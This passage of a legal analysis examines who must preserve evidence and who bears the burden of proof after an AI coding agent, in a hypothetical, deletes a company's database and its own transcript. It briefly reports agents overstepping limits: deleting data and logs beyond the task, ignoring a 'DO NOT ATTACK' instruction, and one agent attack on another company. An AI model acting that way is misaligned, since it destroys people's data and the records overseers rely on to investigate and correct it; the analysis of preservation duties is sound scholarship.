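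In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in the evidence they need. A court following Gervais and Nay would want the transcript to examine how the agent behaved. A court following Ayres and Balkin could ask whether Fernhill should have left a live credential within the agent's reach, or kept its only transcript on a disk the agent could delete. Ruiz can investigate both questions without knowing anything about the agent's purpose. That gives someone whose evidence is gone a strong practical reason to prefer the objective standard, at least for deciding whether Fernhill was careless.

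*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as a new type of actor and argues for designing them to obey human laws. Such an agent might refuse to delete records that its deployer had a duty to keep, but it would need to know about the duty. The deployer probably had no such duty on 3 March.

Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts could draw an adverse inference when a company controls an AI system's deployment but cannot reconstruct what the system did. This inference would help Ruiz more than any of the arguments about intent, because it would not depend on when or why Fernhill lost the transcript. But a federal court would have trouble adopting it for lost electronic records. According to the drafters' note that Allman quotes, Rule 37(e) prevents judges from using state law or their general powers to decide when the severe sanctions are available.

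### When another company holds the record

After 3 March, the only full record of the agent's session was on the developer's servers. Rule 37(e) penalises a party to the lawsuit for its own failure to preserve information. If Ruiz sues only Fernhill, the developer is not a party, and Fernhill can argue that the file that expired on 2 April was never its own.

That answer may not be enough. In American litigation, parties must produce relevant material in their "possession, custody, or control", and courts generally treat a legal right to obtain a document from someone else as control. If Fernhill's contract entitled it to a copy of the session, Ruiz could argue that Fernhill should have requested one in March. Her argument would be much weaker if the contract gave Fernhill no such right or if Fernhill had arranged zero data retention.

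Under a zero-retention arrangement like OpenAI's, it is hard to say which company controlled the agent's encrypted reasoning, because neither could have produced a readable version without the other.

Ruiz could also sue the developer and the tool maker, but this would not retroactively create a duty to preserve evidence. The developer handles sessions for many customers and had no reason to single out Fernhill's until someone reported the accident. The developer had already deleted its copy by 11 April, when Ruiz learned that she had a claim.

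The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* did not face this obstacle, because they accused Tesla itself of hiding or losing the data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

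Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports the plaintiffs' claim that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence, including data and video recorded seconds before the crash. Relatives of other crash victims had already accused Tesla of being slow to hand over data, which Tesla denied. In August 2025 the jury decided against the company and, according to Electrek (2026), awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear from the award how far the dispute over the data influenced the jurors.

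Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In a brief supporting Tesla, filed on 9 July, the Chamber objects to the size of the punitive damages and to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to install non-standard features. If the court focuses on those points, its decision may add little to the law on missing data.

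### What California's AB 316 takes away

Fernhill might respond more simply to the whole claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own. A California law, AB 316, has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so neither Fernhill nor the developer may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

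Legislators were acting before the defence that the AI was responsible had caused much trouble. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with it. It mentions one failed attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

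The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on all evidence of how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 legislators amended it to make clear that defendants may still raise other defences, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the resulting prohibition "narrow but targeted".

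California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously may be very narrow in practice. Fernhill could not argue in a California court that it is not responsible because the agent deleted the database autonomously. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using a credential from the live system, which is nearly the same argument. A court would have to decide how to distinguish evidence about foreseeability from the forbidden defence.

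AB 316 also does not mention lost evidence. If Ruiz asked for an adverse inference, Fernhill could probably still reply that the agent deleted the transcript without anyone's knowledge, because Fernhill would be disputing a sanction rather than defending against the claim that it caused her loss. A judge might think that distinction too fine.

The law also does little to settle whether Fernhill, the tool maker or the developer was responsible. Each may still blame the others, and the records that might have shown who was right are gone.

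## When does the law make the record-keeper prove what happened?

Fernhill had no duty to preserve evidence on the night of 3 March, because nobody at the company expected a lawsuit yet. Statutes and regulations, however, require employers and hospitals to keep certain records even when nobody expects a lawsuit. If such a record is missing, a court can sometimes hold the gap against whoever should have kept it, without finding that anyone meant to hide something. How much the court will then assume varies a good deal.

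### Missing working hours

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Anderson et al. v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946), seven employees and their union sought pay for time that the company's clocks had recorded but the company had not counted as work. The Michigan pottery let workers punch in up to 14 minutes before a shift, after which they walked to their benches, put on aprons, taped their arms and set out their tools. It counted working time only from the next quarter hour, so a worker could go unpaid for as much as 56 recorded minutes a day. An appeals court had ordered the case dismissed, partly because it did not accept an estimated average of the extra time as sufficient proof.

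The Supreme Court thought this standard made the wage law nearly useless. The law required employers to keep proper records of hours, yet an employer would benefit from keeping bad ones if workers lost because they lacked exact figures. Under the Court's rule, the worker must first prove that he did work for which he was not properly paid, and offer enough evidence for a "just and reasonable inference" about the amount of that work. The employer must then produce evidence of the precise amount or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. The same rule applies to an employer that made an honest mistake about which activities count as work.

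The workers still had to prove that the company owed them something. They proved it for the time they spent walking and preparing, which the company had required. They failed to prove it for the time they spent waiting, because they had not shown that they needed to be there. The Court was willing to estimate the amount of the damage only because the damage itself was certain.

A year later, Congress ended employers' duty to pay for most such walking time, but the rule about proof remained in force. The U.S. Department of Labor (2020) used the rule in a brief against Timberline, a company that had not kept reliable records of its employees' hours.

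Ruiz, by contrast, can prove the exact amount of her loss but not that Fernhill was grossly negligent. *Mt. Clemens* does not make it easier to prove that the defendant did anything wrong.

### Missing medical notes

Florida's courts have gone further for patients. Gregoria Valcin had a sterilisation operation, and a year and a half later she nearly died from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The surgeon's report, which would normally describe the operation almost step by step, was missing or inadequate, so her expert could not judge whether the surgeon had taken due care.

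Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), the patient must first satisfy the judge that an essential record is missing or inadequate because of the hospital's negligence, and that this hinders her from establishing a basic case. The jury must then presume that the surgeon was negligent unless the hospital persuades it otherwise by the greater weight of the evidence. Offering some evidence of its own is not enough.

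The lower court had wanted patients to win automatically if a hospital deliberately lost their records. The Supreme Court struck down that rule because due process requires that the hospital have a chance to rebut the presumption. If the loss was deliberate, judges can impose their ordinary sanctions, up to a default judgment, and a jury may infer that the records contained signs of negligence.

The presumption applies only to the party responsible for the missing record. In a case about a girl who developed a jaw disorder after sinus surgery, the trial judge had applied it to both the surgical centre and a separate anaesthesia practice. Judge Silverman (2001), in *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer*, found that only the post-operative notes were deficient. The centre was responsible for those notes, so the practice owed nothing. The family had relied on the presumption and offered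 no expert evidence of the practice's negligence, and the court refused them a second trial to present some. If Ruiz sued all the companies behind the agent, a presumption based on Fernhill's lost transcript would not help her against the developer.

German law presumes less. Under sections 630f and 630h of the German Civil Code's *Title 8. Service contract and similar contracts*, doctors must record essential measures and their results in the patient's file and keep it for ten years after the treatment ends. If a medically necessary measure is not in the file, or the doctor has not kept the file, the court presumes under section 630h(3) that the doctor did not take the measure. The doctor can rebut this, for example with testimony from a nurse who remembers the examination, though few people will remember a single examination ten years later. Altmeyers' *Patient rights act* explains that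 the patient must still prove an error in treatment and that it caused the injury.

This narrow presumption might suit Ruiz well. If Fernhill had a legal duty to record the limits it sets for an agent, and the record was gone, a court could presume that the engineer set no limits. Ruiz would still have to argue that this was grossly negligent. The engineer could still testify that he wrote "test system only", but he would now have to convince the court. *Valcin* could help her less, because it presumes ordinary negligence and Fernhill's terms exclude liability for that.

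Section 630f also requires that when a doctor corrects an entry, the original stay visible, along with the date of the change. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an electronic file whose software lets users change entries without leaving a trace does not in itself indicate that the doctor carried out the measures recorded there. Most agents' transcripts are plain files that anyone with access can edit, so under similar reasoning even a surviving transcript might be weak evidence for the company that presents it.

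### Outside hospitals

Florida's judges have disagreed about whether *Valcin* extends beyond medical records. In one case, a repairman fell from a ladder he had borrowed from a hotel, and the hotel destroyed the ladder the same day. The trial judge told the jury to presume that the ladder was defective and had caused the fall. Judge Farmer (2005), in *American Hospitality Management, etc. v. Hettiger, III*, ordered a new trial, reasoning that *Valcin* rested on the unusual duties health care providers have over patients' records, which are not "ordinary business records". At the new trial, jurors might be allowed to infer negligence from the ladder's destruction, but the judge could not require them to presume it.

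Five weeks later, the Florida Supreme Court decided *Martino v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2005), a case about a shopping cart that had collapsed under a bag of salt. Wal-Mart could not produce the cart or the video. The court refused to let the customer bring a separate claim for the lost evidence and said that the remedy was the *Valcin* presumption and sanctions. It did not suggest that these were only for patients. But it did not decide whether Wal-Mart had any duty to keep the cart. Justice Wells, joined by one colleague, thought it had none, because no statute, regulation, court order or discovery rule required it. Wells also asked how many warehouses a shop would need to store everything that anyone might sue over.

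Florida now has a standard burden-shifting instruction for other kinds of case, but defendants can resist it in several ways. Judge Bokor (2025), in *Wal-Mart Stores East, LP v. Elida Maria Garcia Pineda*, held that a duty to preserve evidence must come from a contract, a statute or a discovery request. Pineda had slipped in a store, and two and a half minutes of the surveillance video were missing. Because the video was electronic, the court also applied a Florida rule that closely follows the federal Rule 37(e), including the requirement of an intent to deprive. Maderal Byrne (2026), a Miami law firm, describes a January 2026 decision that overturned a $5.5 million verdict against Walgreens because the trial judge had shifted the burden only after Walgreens had finished presenting its case.

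An agent's transcript looks more like an ordinary business record than like a surgeon's report. If no statute requires Fernhill to keep one, contract is the only item on Bokor's list that Ruiz can rely on. A promise in Fernhill's terms to keep records of everything that changes a customer's booking might be enough, but few companies would make that promise voluntarily.

### Breaking a retention rule

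Robert Byrnie was 64 and had taught high school art for more than 21 years when the public schools in Cromwell, Connecticut, turned him down for a part-time job. They hired a 42-year-old woman who had never taught art at that level. The school board said he had interviewed badly, but documents from the hiring process had since gone missing. The Second Circuit revived his claim that the board had rejected him because of his age and sex in *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001).

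A federal regulation required the board to keep hiring records for two years. Public Personnel Law's *Destruction of records that may be relevant in pending litigation* (2011) quotes Judge Rosemary Pooler's holding that violating such a regulation "can amount to a breach of duty". The claimant then doesn't have to show that the employer could foresee a lawsuit. Hogan Lovells' *Spoliation by Oversight* notes that employers have this duty before litigation is foreseeable, but objects that companies that were merely ill-informed, or slow to write a retention policy, deserve less blame than those that destroy evidence during a lawsuit. That is a fair point about blame, but Ruiz needs a duty that begins this early.

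Besides the duty, *Coale v. Metro North Railroad Co* (2021) requires a claimant to show that the party destroyed the records with a "culpable state of mind" and that the records were relevant enough to support the claim. Coale's motion had failed earlier because he could not show relevance. A claimant who proves all three gets only a permissive inference, which means that jurors may conclude the records would have helped the claimant, and the employer can use any evidence to persuade them otherwise. The court in *Byrnie* also limited the inference to people whom the regulation was meant to protect. If a security regulation required Fernhill to keep its logs to trace intruders, Ruiz might not qualify.

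In 2001 negligence counted as a culpable state of mind. Under Rule 37(e) it no longer does for electronic records, as the Second Circuit confirmed in February 2025 in a case about missing video of a man being tased. The older standard still applies to paper records, and in 2025 a U.S. District Court applied it to a cannabis seller's handwritten sales ledgers. If Fernhill's engineer had carelessly thrown away a notebook that he was legally required to keep, Ruiz would be in a stronger position in a federal court than she is with a deleted transcript.

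| Rule | Duty | Trigger | What the court assumes | How the record-keeper can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, U.S. Supreme Court | Employer must record hours | Records inadequate, and worker proves some unpaid work | A reasonable estimate of the amount | Show the precise amount, or that the estimate is unreasonable |
| Surgical notes, Florida Supreme Court | Hospital must make and keep notes | Essential notes missing through negligence, which hinders the patient's case | The surgeon was negligent | Prove due care by the greater weight of the evidence |
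| Treatment records, German Civil Code | Doctor must record essential measures and keep the file ten years | No entry, or no file | The doctor did not take the measure | Prove that the doctor took it |
| Hiring records, Second Circuit | Employer must keep records for a fixed period | Loss in breach of the regulation, a culpable state of mind, and relevance | Jurors may infer that the records favoured the applicant | Persuade jurors not to draw the inference |

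### The idea of logging by design

In November 2019, the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies proposed a rule of this kind for machines. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, recommended that producers build in a way to record how a technology operates if that information is typically essential for finding out whether one of its risks materialised. The group called this "logging by design". The duty would depend on whether logging was proportionate, given its cost and feasibility, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information, and the effect on other people's rights.

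The group then recommended that, if the log is absent or the victim does not get reasonable access to it, the court should presume whatever condition of liability the missing information would have proved, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. For Ruiz, that condition could be gross negligence. This is more generous to the victim than *Valcin*, where the presumption covers only ordinary negligence. But the rule could be hard to apply, because a full transcript might bear on the instruction, the approval, the summary and the model's reasoning, and someone would have to decide which of these the missing file "would have proved".

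The experts also recognized that the operator, the company using the technology, might have to pay for a gap in the record that it did not create. They recommended letting an operator that loses a case because of the presumption recover the money from a producer that failed to provide logging. Fernhill might not benefit, because its harness did write a transcript but stored it where the agent could delete it.

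The Commission used only part of the idea in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. Under Article 3, a court could order a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. But the order covered only evidence "at its disposal", so a company whose log had never existed, or was already gone, would not have disobeyed it. Unlike in the 2019 version, a missing log would not by itself trigger the presumption.

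Article 4 added a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant first had to establish the fault, either with evidence or through the Article 3 presumption. The claimant also had to show that the fault had probably influenced the output and that the output had led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court also considered causation excessively difficult to prove. A coding agent at a booking company would probably not have been high-risk. The proposal also did not cover contract claims, such as Ruiz's claim against Fernhill.

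In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union did adopt a companion law, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Even a careful manufacturer is liable for damage that its defective product causes, but the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

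Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter for a transcript of several million words.

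Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume a defect:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

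The first has the same weakness as the withdrawn proposal, because a developer that deleted its copy of a session after 30 days no longer has it at its disposal. The second partly keeps the idea of logging by design, since the directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. But it applies only where another law requires the logging, as the EU's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. A product may also still count as having the means to log even if its own agent can delete the log.

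Under Article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". She must also show that what she wants presumed is likely. The words "in particular" allow her to argue that a lost transcript is an excessive difficulty too, although no court has yet had the chance to decide this. She still needs some evidence, because if she knows only that her files are gone, the court has no basis for finding a defect likely.

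Suppose someone's agent erases her family photographs and its own transcript, and that, as in Ruiz's case, a careless instruction, a fault in the harness and a fault in the model are equally likely causes. Under the ordinary rule, she cannot prove that any one of them caused the loss. But if the tool maker sells the harness and the model together as one product, it is liable for defects in both, and the chance that its product was defective is two in three. Much of the help comes from making one defendant liable for both faults. She might not even need Article 10(4) if a court accepts that an agent which wipes a home directory when told to tidy a folder has obviously malfunctioned.

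The directive covers few other losses that agents have caused so far. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Fernhill and PocketOS. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction of data that is not used for professional purposes. The preamble excludes data used even partly for work, so a freelance photographer who keeps family and client pictures in one collection could lose the claim. If the owner can restore the data from a backup free of charge, there may be no material loss to compensate.

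Ruiz is a natural person, but the booking data belonged to Fernhill's business, and her $9,000 is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover by itself. She also could not use the directive against Fernhill merely for deploying the agent, because Fernhill did not make it. Even if all of this had happened in Europe, with an agent marketed in 2027, she would have to rely on national law.

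### When the record-keeper is also a victim

The pottery company benefited from work it had not paid for, and in the hospital's case it was the patient, Valcin, who nearly died. Fernhill, by contrast, lost its own database, along with a transcript that might have cleared it. It therefore seems harsh to treat Fernhill like an employer that saves money by keeping poor time records.

As between Fernhill and Ruiz, though, the comparison mostly holds. The Court in *Mt. Clemens* reasoned that the employer had the duty to keep the records and was in a position to know the facts, while the workers rarely kept records of their own. It did not rely on any suspicion that the company was hiding something. Fernhill was likewise in a far better position than Ruiz to know what its agent was doing. It also still needs an incentive to preserve the records, despite its own losses. A company has good reason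 to protect its database, but less reason to protect a transcript whose main readers, after an accident, may be the people suing it. However, all four of the older rules start from a duty to keep records, and Ruiz can't point to such a duty on Fernhill's part.

The comparison is much weaker if Fernhill sues the tool maker over the lost database. Fernhill would then be both the injured claimant and the company that held the missing record. A presumption against whoever held the file would defeat Fernhill's claim even if the harness was to blame, but a presumption against the tool maker would reward Fernhill for losing evidence that might have shown a careless instruction. *Kretzer* suggests looking at who was responsible for the particular record. If the harness put the transcript by default in a folder that the agent could delete, and Fernhill had no warning, the tool maker looks more like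 the hospital. Fernhill looks more like the hospital if it had turned off a setting that sent copies elsewhere.

The comparison with an employer or a hospital does not fit the owner of the family photographs at all. She "kept" the transcript only in the sense that the harness saved it on her laptop, and she may never have known it was there. Employers and hospitals keep records as part of their business and usually know far more than the person suing them. In her dispute, the tool maker fits that description, because its software wrote the file and set where it was saved.

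## What must be preserved after an incident, and by whom?

Fernhill's transcript was gone within minutes, but the developer had a copy of nearly everything in it for up to 30 days afterwards, and getting that copy only required asking in time. American law has a procedure for preserving records, the litigation hold, but it is based on the assumption that people do the deleting.

### The hold in *Zubulake*

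Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued her employer UBS for sex discrimination and retaliation. She said the proof was in her colleagues' emails, which existed only on UBS's systems. When UBS restored its backup tapes, six and part of a seventh were missing. Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, set out rules that American courts still cite.

The duty to preserve evidence starts when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Zubulake filed an official complaint in August 2001, but Scheindlin ruled that the duty began that April, because almost everyone who worked with her already expected her to sue. Colleagues had shown this by labelling emails about her as privileged legal correspondence, even though no lawyer was copied in. The duty would not normally have begun if only one or two employees had worried that she might sue.

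From then on, a company must suspend its routine deletion of relevant material. It must keep what the "key players" have at that date or create later, but not "every shred of paper". It can usually go on recycling backup tapes that exist only for disaster recovery, but it must keep any tapes it can identify as holding a key player's documents if those documents exist nowhere else. At Fernhill the agent is the closest equivalent to a key player, so this exception would cover any old backup of the disk that held its transcripts.

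UBS had told its staff in August 2001 to keep everything relevant, but they still lost tapes and deleted emails. Scheindlin refused an adverse inference at this stage because Zubulake could not show that the lost emails would have helped her. She granted one in a later opinion, after finding that UBS had destroyed evidence wilfully. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Duty to Preserve E-Data When Litigation Threatens* recounts that UBS's lawyers had failed to tell one key employee about the hold and had never asked another for her files. Many courts now expect lawyers to check that a hold is working. Under Rule 37(e), negligence is no longer enough for an adverse inference over lost electronic records, but the duty to preserve them remains.

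### When an accident starts the duty

The duty to preserve evidence begins when there is a "credible probability" of litigation, according to the *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), by a working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. The test is what a reasonable company would have foreseen, rather than what the company actually foresaw.

Courts disagree about whether an accident makes a lawsuit foreseeable. One federal judge thought a suit was foreseeable from the moment a city learned that a police officer had been in a fatal crash, while another held that a customer's fall in a grocery store did not make one foreseeable. The Sedona Conference suggests asking whether such events have usually led to lawsuits in the company's experience. Fernhill could reply that customers who lose a booking normally accept a refund, much as an insurer can receive a claim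 without expecting to be sued over it. That argument is decent for a single lost booking, but much weaker when Fernhill has lost every booking made since its last backup and cannot warn the people concerned. It would be foolish to wait for certainty, because a hold that starts on 3 March and proves unnecessary would be a very small burden on Fernhill.

### Putting a hold on an agent

A hold notice normally goes to the people who have relevant information and to the "data stewards" who run the systems that store it. The Sedona Conference recommends that recipients acknowledge the notice and that the company send reminders, monitor compliance, and release the hold when the duty to preserve ends. According to commentary cited in Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, that duty may also cover material that generative AI processes on cloud services, and failing to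 preserve it may have consequences under Rule 37(e).

K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that a notice telling employees not to delete anything may achieve nothing if the vendor's settings keep deleting data. An agent makes this worse, because Fernhill's engineer could obey the notice while an agent he had started wiped another disk. Fernhill could paste the notice into the agent's instructions, but it might be lost when those instructions are summarized. The model might also not follow it, as Mythos 5 sometimes did not follow the heading "DO NOT ATTACK". A hold on an agent therefore has to change what the agent can do.

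Fernhill should first stop the agent, then freeze its machine instead of restarting it. A restart can destroy evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that resets had removed recent activity from many of OpenAI's transcripts. Nobody should question the agent in the original session, because each question and answer adds text and may trigger another summary. Anyone who wants to ask it what happened can use a copy.

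The next step is to withdraw the agent's power to delete by disabling its credentials, after recording what each one allowed and who created it. *Agentic AI as Evidence* (Riper, 2026) lists who configured the agent's authority among the first things an investigator needs to know, and a hasty clean-up of access tokens could erase that information. The credentials of other agents that use the same account also need to be recorded and disabled, including those of agents that run on a schedule.

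Fernhill must then suspend log rotation, in which software overwrites or discards old logs. If related agents have to keep working, it should also turn off automatic summarising, or save the full conversation before each summary.

The next step is to copy the disk. Scheindlin suggested that one way to comply is to take a mirror image of the computer system when the duty to preserve begins. If the machine still exists, a full image is better than a copy of the visible files because it may include remnants of deleted ones. Fernhill's disk no longer exists, so only the infrastructure provider might have a copy. The request for that copy cannot wait until the earlier steps are finished. Railway still had PocketOS's data while Crane believed it was lost, but another company may have only a short time to recover its data.

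Fernhill also needs to save everything that shaped the agent's behaviour:

- standing instructions, and any notes that the agent keeps as memory between sessions
- the list of tools, their versions, and what the agent could do without approval
- the identity and permissions under which each action ran
- the exact version of the model and its settings

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends capturing most of this on every run, because the full context is in one place only at the moment before the harness sends it to the model, and after an accident Fernhill can save only what is left. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds system documentation and information about the tools to the list, and proposes that both developers and deployers retain such material for investigators.

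The model version matters because even closely related models such as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently in AISI's tests. An investigator who replayed an incident with the wrong version could easily clear a model that was at fault.

Last, Fernhill sends preservation requests to the other three companies. A request for "all relevant data" will probably fail, because the developer handles an enormous number of sessions. Fernhill should give its account number, the time of the session and any request identifiers it still has. It should ask the developer for the prompts, replies and encrypted reasoning, and the tool maker for any record of approvals. It also needs the disk and access logs from the infrastructure provider.

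To check the hold, an administrator can put a dummy file beside the preserved records and try to delete it with the agent's credentials. If the deletion succeeds, the hold does not protect the records from the agent.

### How long the developers keep their copies

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best-known coding agents, both publish a 30-day limit on data retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* applies the limit to API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for other agreements, usage policy enforcement and legal requirements. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer, according to its policy as quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*. Because 30 days is a maximum, either developer could delete its copy sooner.

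By September 2026, Anthropic's newer documentation, *API and data retention*, stated that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for designated "Covered Models", which require 30 days' retention. This is hard to reconcile with the general 30-day rule, so a customer should ask which policy applies to its account on the first day after an incident.

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer does not store prompts or replies after answering a request. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automatic checks for misuse. These results might show that a check flagged the session, but they could not replace a record of the conversation. A copy of the conversation may still exist without the customer realising it, because Anthropic requires zero-retention customers to turn retention on for any workspace that uses a Covered Model.

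Some transcripts last far longer. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of their own use, stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on users' machines for six years by default. It does not capture sessions under zero retention. If Fernhill used a service like this, a full copy of the transcript could have survived even if the agent deleted the local one.

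### Fernhill's first 30 days

Suppose that Fernhill had a 30-day contract, and that the other companies deleted records as quickly as the fastest real examples do.

| Deadline | What Fernhill should do | What it may lose by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, first hour | Freeze the machine, disable the credentials, and ask the infrastructure provider to keep the deleted disk and database | Recoverable copies; the register of helper agents, if the harness clears it as OpenClaw does |
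| 4 March, 24 hours | Copy the remaining logs and write to the developer and tool maker | Runtime logs, which OpenClaw deletes after 24 hours |
| 5 March, 48 hours | Get the infrastructure provider's written confirmation, or a copy | The disk, if recovery ends after 48 hours as it can at Railway |
| 6 March, 72 hours | Send hold notices to staff, record the engineer's account and test the hold | Details of the engineer's memory; anything that other agents delete |
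| 17 March, two weeks | Get the developer's copy, or have lawyers press for it | Time to negotiate or go to court |
| 2 April, 30 days | Nothing more, if the developer has refused | The developer's copy |

Under a zero-retention contract, the letter of 4 March would arrive too late to preserve the conversation. Fernhill would have to rely on whatever the infrastructure provider could recover.

Fernhill may also prefer not to send the letter, because the copy might show that the engineer gave a careless instruction, and in March Ruiz does not know that there is anything to ask for. The litigation hold has a serious weakness in agent cases, because the company that can save the evidence in time is often the one the evidence would hurt. The duty to preserve has force mainly because a court may later ask why nobody sent the letter.

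The developer can also ignore the letter. According to The Sedona Conference, even a company subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit need not suspend its normal deletion. It must only avoid knowingly destroying what the subpoena covers, and that duty ends once it has handed the material over. In March there is no lawsuit or subpoena, so Fernhill's letter is only a request.

The letter is more likely to create a duty to preserve records if it gives the developer reason to expect a claim against itself. A court held that a venture capital firm that had invested in Napster, the music-sharing service, had no general duty to preserve its records when it received a subpoena. The duty began a month later, when it became clear that record companies were pursuing Napster's investors. If Fernhill thinks the model may have been at fault, it should say so plainly in the letter.

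A contract would be more reliable. If Fernhill's agreement entitles it to the developer's records on request, the Sedona Conference thinks Fernhill may itself have to tell the developer to preserve them.

### Does retiring a model destroy evidence?

Investigators can replay an incident only if they can still run the same model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident. They should also have complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, and be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR would like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what effect those parts had.

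Running the model and searching its training data require preservation as well as access. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, must still exist, along with software that can run them. The developer must also have kept the training data.

A developer can retire a model without destroying any of this by keeping the weights in storage. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But preserved weights are of little use to investigators who can't run them. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The evidence presumably still exists, but Wijk and colleagues report that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model.

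OpenAI had an obvious reason to lock away a model whose agents had just broken into another company. As a sensible compromise, the developer could run the model in a sealed environment, on situations investigators choose, and give them all the results. This would protect the weights, but investigators would have to trust that the developer was running the right model.

If a developer deletes a model's weights after it has reason to expect a lawsuit about the model's behaviour, a court should probably treat this like deleting emails. It is harder to say how much else the developer must keep. American courts limit the duty to preserve evidence to what is proportionate to the case. In a dispute over Ruiz's $9,000, a judge might expect the developer to keep the session and the model, but probably not a full archive of the model's training. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could justify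 requiring much more.

Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the developer or tool maker that puts it on the market) to investigate a serious incident after reporting it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes.

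This rule is useful because a developer's first instinct after an accident is to fix the model. But it only requires the provider to inform the authorities before making the change, not to wait for permission or keep an unaltered copy. Its literal wording also restricts only investigations, so a provider might argue that an urgent repair was corrective action and therefore exempt. The rule does not cover a deployer such as Fernhill, whose agent is unlikely to be high-risk anyway. A short requirement to save the original system before changing it would help investigators more, and would not delay a repair by much.

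### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The main test of a broad hold on AI records came from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other plaintiffs were suing OpenAI over its use of their work. ChatGPT's answers were possible evidence, and OpenAI had been deleting large numbers of them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, the output logs it would otherwise delete. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) notes that she did so even though the deletions reportedly followed OpenAI's standard practice. Once the duty to preserve has begun, following an ordinary retention schedule does not excuse deleting records covered by that duty.

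The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and others that privacy laws might have required OpenAI to delete. The publishers had reason to want these, because someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers on its Enterprise plan or API customers with zero-retention contracts. So even this broad hold would not have preserved a copy of Fernhill's session if Fernhill had a zero-retention contract.

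OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had often told ChatGPT about their health or their marriages. At least one user tried to intervene and described the order as mass surveillance. Wang rejected that description because OpenAI was keeping the data for a lawsuit, not handing it to the government. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The court formally lifted it in October under an agreement between the parties, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

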